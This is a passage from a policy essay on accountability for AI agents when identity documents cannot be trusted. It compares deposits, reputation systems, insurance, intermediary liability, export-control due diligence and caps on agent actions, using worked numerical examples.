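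A hostile government could supply all the proofs at once for one of its own operatives. It could register an invented birth, issue a genuine passport, open a tax file, order a phone company to create ten years of bills and tell the neighbours what to say. World ID might also accept the operative, who is a real person with real irises. Asking for another document from the same country would add almost no assurance, because the government could supply that too.

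A relying party can ask for evidence that the government does not control. Evidence that predates the false identity is especially useful. Sergey Cherkasov, the Russian spy who posed as the Brazilian Victor Muller Ferreira, first entered Brazil on a Russian passport. If border officials had taken his fingerprints and the identity office had compared them with Ferreira's, the match would have shown that one man was using both names.

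But foreign evidence isn't always independent. Cherkasov obtained his American visas and degree using his false Brazilian identity, Ferreira, so they added little evidence that Ferreira was real, even though Russia didn't control them.

Asking for foreign evidence can also favour operatives over honest people, because a spy who travels for work will probably have foreign records and a dissident who has never been allowed to travel will not. Suppose that 1,000 honest citizens and ten operatives apply, and that 15% of the citizens and 80% of the operatives have foreign records. The requirement would exclude 850 honest people and only two operatives, raising the operatives' share of accepted applicants from 1% to about 5%.

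The requirement makes more sense for a sensitive job than for an order of pumps, since few governments would spend years building a false identity to steal €40,000. More proofs would also not expose a rented identity, such as those some North Korean IT workers used, because the passport, bank history and neighbours' accounts could all match the real person who rents it out.

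## Holding agents to account when identity cannot be trusted

Since a rented identity can pass every check, relying parties need protection that works even when the name doesn't reveal who is responsible. He et al. doubt that anything can fully replace a name. They argue that when an agent commits fraud or breaks a contract, only a reliable way to trace the act to a specific legal person carries legal force.

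They consider three other approaches useful but insufficient. Monitoring what agents do can leave a victim with a perfect record of the fraud but no one to sue. A bad reputation warns other people but doesn't repay the victim. Preventive controls always miss something, and anyone harmed as a result still needs someone to sue.

### Whether only tracing has legal force

Like the general case for identity binding, the argument holds only if the record is true and a court can reach the person it names. Otherwise the trace leads to an invented director, or the case ends in a judgment that nobody enforces. Because He and colleagues define accountability as a path that works when someone lawfully uses it, their claim is about what a successful trace can do. It doesn't show that traces will usually succeed.

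The other approaches depend less on the issuer. A log can show that forty agents gave the same delivery address, whatever names they used. An operator using a false name can still have reason to protect its reputation, as long as starting again under another name is hard or expensive. Payment before shipping protects the seller whether or not Norvane exists.

Prevention and tracing both miss some harm. Suppose agents commit 100 frauds of $1,000 each. If tracing recovers the money in five cases, the victims get back $5,000. A control that blocks 60 of the frauds saves $60,000.

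Courts can also act against property without finding its owner. In Britain and the United States, someone whose cargo was damaged at sea can ask a court to have the ship seized and sold to pay the claim, even if the shipowner never appears. An agent has no physical property to seize, but its operator can be required to deposit money that a victim can claim.

### Deposits

Suppose an operator is thinking about cheating once, for a gain of *g*. The victim detects the cheating with probability *d*, in which case the operator loses a deposit *D*. With probability *q*, the authorities also trace a detected cheat and impose a penalty worth *S*. The operator's expected loss is *d*(*D* + *qS*), so cheating doesn't pay if

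*D* ≥ *g*/*d* − *qS*

Suppose cheating brings a gain of $1,000, with a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $5,000. If the authorities trace and punish 30% of detected cheats, the deposit must be at least $2,000 − $1,500 = $500. If they never succeed, it must be at least $2,000. If they succeed 40% of the time, the threat of punishment is enough without a deposit.

Requiring a separate deposit for each agent also makes a Sybil attack expensive. Someone with 1,000 agents would have to lock up $2 million, even if the relying party didn't know that the agents had the same owner.

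Deposits work less well for large purchases on credit. The seller in Lisbon was certain to notice that no money had arrived, so *d* was 1. With no prospect of punishment, the deposit would have had to equal the full €40,000, and Norvane might as well have paid in advance. A deposit would be more useful to an honest company that ordered regularly, because the same money could cover one order after another.

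Someone also has to hold the deposit and decide when the operator forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, note that a deposit needs a central authority to judge misbehaviour, whereas an entry fee does not. That authority can make mistakes or be corrupt. If it wrongly takes the deposits of 2% of honest operators each year, and each deposit is $2,000, honest operators lose an average of $40 a year.

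The formula also sets the highest amounts for people in countries where tracing rarely works, however honest they are. An operator in a country with good courts might borrow $500 at 5% interest, which costs $25 a year. An equally honest operator elsewhere might have to borrow $2,000 at 30%, which costs $600 a year, and anyone who cannot borrow is excluded.

### What newcomers pay when names are free

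Operators without savings can put a good reputation at stake instead. Friedman and Resnick study how well this works when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs, round after round, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 1 point | You lose 1 point |
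| You cheat | You get 2 points | You get nothing |

Everyone can see what each name has done before. After every round, a share *α* of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new one and look like a newcomer. Players could agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single malicious player or honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

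A sturdier solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. A player who abandons a bad name has to go through this again, so cheating stops being worthwhile. The average score per round falls from 1 to about

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

The average is about 0.95 if 10% of players leave each round, and about 0.89 if 20% leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other set of rules that players would willingly follow does significantly better.

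Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when new names are free, even if most newcomers are honest. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. The problem could be worse for agents, because operators can start and discard them far faster than people join and leave a website. Attaching reputation to a long-lasting key that one operator uses for all its agents would reduce the number of newcomers.

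An entry fee could replace the dues, but it may exclude the poor without deterring the rich. Friedman and Resnick imagine that money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. If 10% of players leave each round, a player stays for ten rounds on average and can expect to earn about ten points, so a poor player will refuse to pay a fee worth more than ten points to them. A rich player gains one extra point by cheating but must then pay the fee again for a new name. To deter cheating, the fee must therefore be worth at least one point to a rich player. The same fee would be worth at least 100 points to a poor player, who would refuse to pay it.

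Deposits have a similar weakness, although honest people get them back. An intelligence service can easily afford to lose a $2,000 deposit, which may be more money than a village trader has ever had.

Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym for each setting, such as a group of related websites. This restores almost full cooperation without fees or real names. But, like the issuer of a personhood credential, the intermediary has to make sure nobody enrols twice.

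### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

Even a true and permanent name is of limited use if its holder cannot pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) observes that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. Such people take part in risky activities too often and take too little care.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and paying someone $2,000 to review its large orders would cut that chance to 5%. The review prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth the cost. But an operator with only $30,000 to lose saves 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, and will skip the review.

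The calculation assumes *strict liability*, under which the operator pays for any harm the agent causes. Under a *negligence* rule, an operator who takes proper care owes nothing. The review would then remove all $3,000 of expected liability (10% of $30,000), so the operator would pay for it. Shavell shows that negligence rules generally give people with few assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. But an operator with less than $20,000 would still skip the review, and a shell company with no assets has no financial reason to take care.

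In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that economists have often treated wrongdoers who cannot pay and wrongdoers nobody can find as the same problem, and propose separating the two. The distinction is useful for AI agents because the threat of prison might deter a straw principal who has no savings, but it won't deter a hidden operator. A deposit can deter both, because the victim can be paid from it without finding the wrongdoer or waiting for them to earn money.

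The law could instead require every operator to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes people who could pay for the harm they are likely to cause, but not for the worst case. A chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected damage is only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some people who would be willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm.

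Insurance is less of a burden on people with few assets. Shavell gives the example of someone who owns $100,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance this person expects to lose only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of about $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm. An insurer that can see how careful its customers are can charge the careful ones less. If it can't, compulsory insurance may make people more careless, because the insurer pays for their accidents.

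An insurer could also cover the losses an agent causes, in place of a deposit. If 2% of customers cheat and the insurer pays out $2,000 each time, it has to charge each customer at least $40. An honest trader can afford $40 more easily than $2,000, but a fraudster will also pay $40 to make $1,000, so insurance compensates the victim without deterring the fraud. If fraudsters hear about the offer and make up 20% of customers, the premium rises to $400 and honest customers start to leave.

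Insurance is better suited to accidents than to fraud. An insurer can check an agent's spending limits and logs, but it can't see whether the principal intends to cheat. To cover fraud, it could ask new customers for a small deposit and increase their cover as they build a good record. A trade association could also post deposits for members it knows personally, which would give it a reason to vouch only for people it trusts.

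### Companies within reach

Chan and colleagues mention insurers among the companies that could take on some responsibility for an agent. The law could also place responsibility on companies the operator depends on. Shavell's 1986 paper explains that this reduces risk only when the company has assets to lose and can control what the wrongdoer does.

| Company | What it can do | How an operator can avoid it |
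|---|---|---|
| Host of the agent's software | Shut the agent down and keep its logs | Run the software on their own computer |
| Provider of computing power | Cut off the chips that run the AI model | Buy chips, or use a small model that needs few |
| AI company | Close the account and search its logs | Use a model that anyone can download |
| Payment firm | Hold, refuse or reverse payments | Buy on credit, or use cash or cryptocurrency |

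No single company can stop every operator. A payment firm could not have blocked the pump order, because it was placed on credit, but the company that rented out the storage unit may know who paid for the unit.

A US rule of November 2026 shows how much governments can ask such companies to find out about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop Chinese companies, and those from certain other countries, from training advanced AI models on American chips in data centres abroad. Before the rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from renting out computing power in this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

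Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

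Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed places. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider can't protect itself by choosing not to ask. A single check at the time of sale may not be enough, because the rule also applies if a data centre later changes how it uses the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

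The rule would do little to trace the operator of an ordinary agent, who needs far fewer than 760 chips. It also concerns where a customer's owners are based, not who is responsible for a particular act. Even the owners' location can be hard to establish when the registered owner is a nominee.

A broader objection to such rules is that they make private companies judge foreign documents. A cloud company's compliance staff may have to decide whether an extract from an unfamiliar company register is genuine, and a customer they refuse may have no right of appeal. Defenders can reply that companies already make these decisions when they choose which passports to accept, and that with a public rule they at least know what to look for. A company that is penalized for its mistakes also has a reason to check carefully, which a corrupt registry does not.

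But liability can lead these companies, like banks, to turn honest customers away. Suppose a provider earns $20 a year from each customer in a certain country, and one customer in 1,000 causes $50,000 of harm for which the provider is liable. The expected liability is $50 per customer, so the provider will refuse all 1,000, even though 999 are honest. If the law caps liability at $10,000 per case, the expected liability falls to $10 per customer and serving them becomes worthwhile.

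Holding companies responsible mainly for what they do after a credible warning would be better still. A host can shut down an agent that someone has reported for fraud without deciding whether anyone's passport is genuine. False reports would be a risk, so the operator should be able to see the complaint and answer it. This approach doesn't help the first victim, but it limits the number of later ones.

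### Limits on what agents can do

Relying parties can also limit the damage an agent can do, whoever is behind it. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises public services and businesses to check any evidence an agent carries about its operator and permissions. Before any important action, they should also put safeguards in place, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for the person's confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo it.

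These limits matter because many agents carry no evidence. Some work through the customer's browser or phone with the customer's login, so the service may be unable to tell them from the customer. Loosemore therefore warns services to treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting.

Confirmation and receipts mainly protect honest principals whose agents have misunderstood them or been hijacked. They wouldn't have protected the seller in Lisbon, because whoever was behind Norvane would have confirmed the order. Caps and delays offer more protection against a dishonest principal. If tracing never works, a cap that lowers the possible gain from cheating from $1,000 to $100 also lowers the deposit needed from $2,000 to $200, which more honest people can afford. A delay before money leaves an account gives the victim time to notice a problem.

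Only some of an agent's actions can be reversed. A hotel can cancel a false booking, but nobody can recall a leaked document or recover the missing pumps. Chan and colleagues point out that one organisation can benefit from tools for undoing agents' actions even if few others adopt them, whereas agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. But reversal also enables fraud, since a buyer can receive goods and then cancel the payment.

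An escrow service can protect both sides by holding the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Friedman and Resnick caution that such services add significant costs. A 2% fee on the pump order would be €800, a lot for a routine purchase but much less than the €40,000 the seller lost.

Limits on individual actions don't prevent overload from large numbers of legitimate requests. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People were behind these objections, but agents acting alone could add to the same pressure. Requiring a deposit would reduce the number of requests, but it would also discourage poorer residents from using a legal right.

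### Remedies for each kind of failure

The best remedy depends on how the issuer has failed. For example, a deposit can deter ordinary fraudsters who buy identities from corrupt clerks, but a government that creates false identities can afford to lose the deposit.

| Issuer's failure | Suitable remedies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Low limits that rise with a good payment record; deposits posted by an association that knows the person | Honest newcomers can do less business at first |
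| Carelessness | Evidence from an independent source; insurance against mistakes | Premiums rise if fraudsters learn to exploit the mistakes |
| Corruption | A deposit for each agent; a cap on total exposure to the issuer's customers | Honest customers of the issuer face the same costs |
| Deceit | Payment before delivery; delays and strict caps on actions that nobody can undo | Honest users face the same delays and caps |
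| Hostility | Deposits and payment records under a pseudonym, held outside the issuer's control | A victim may be unable to recover more than the deposit |
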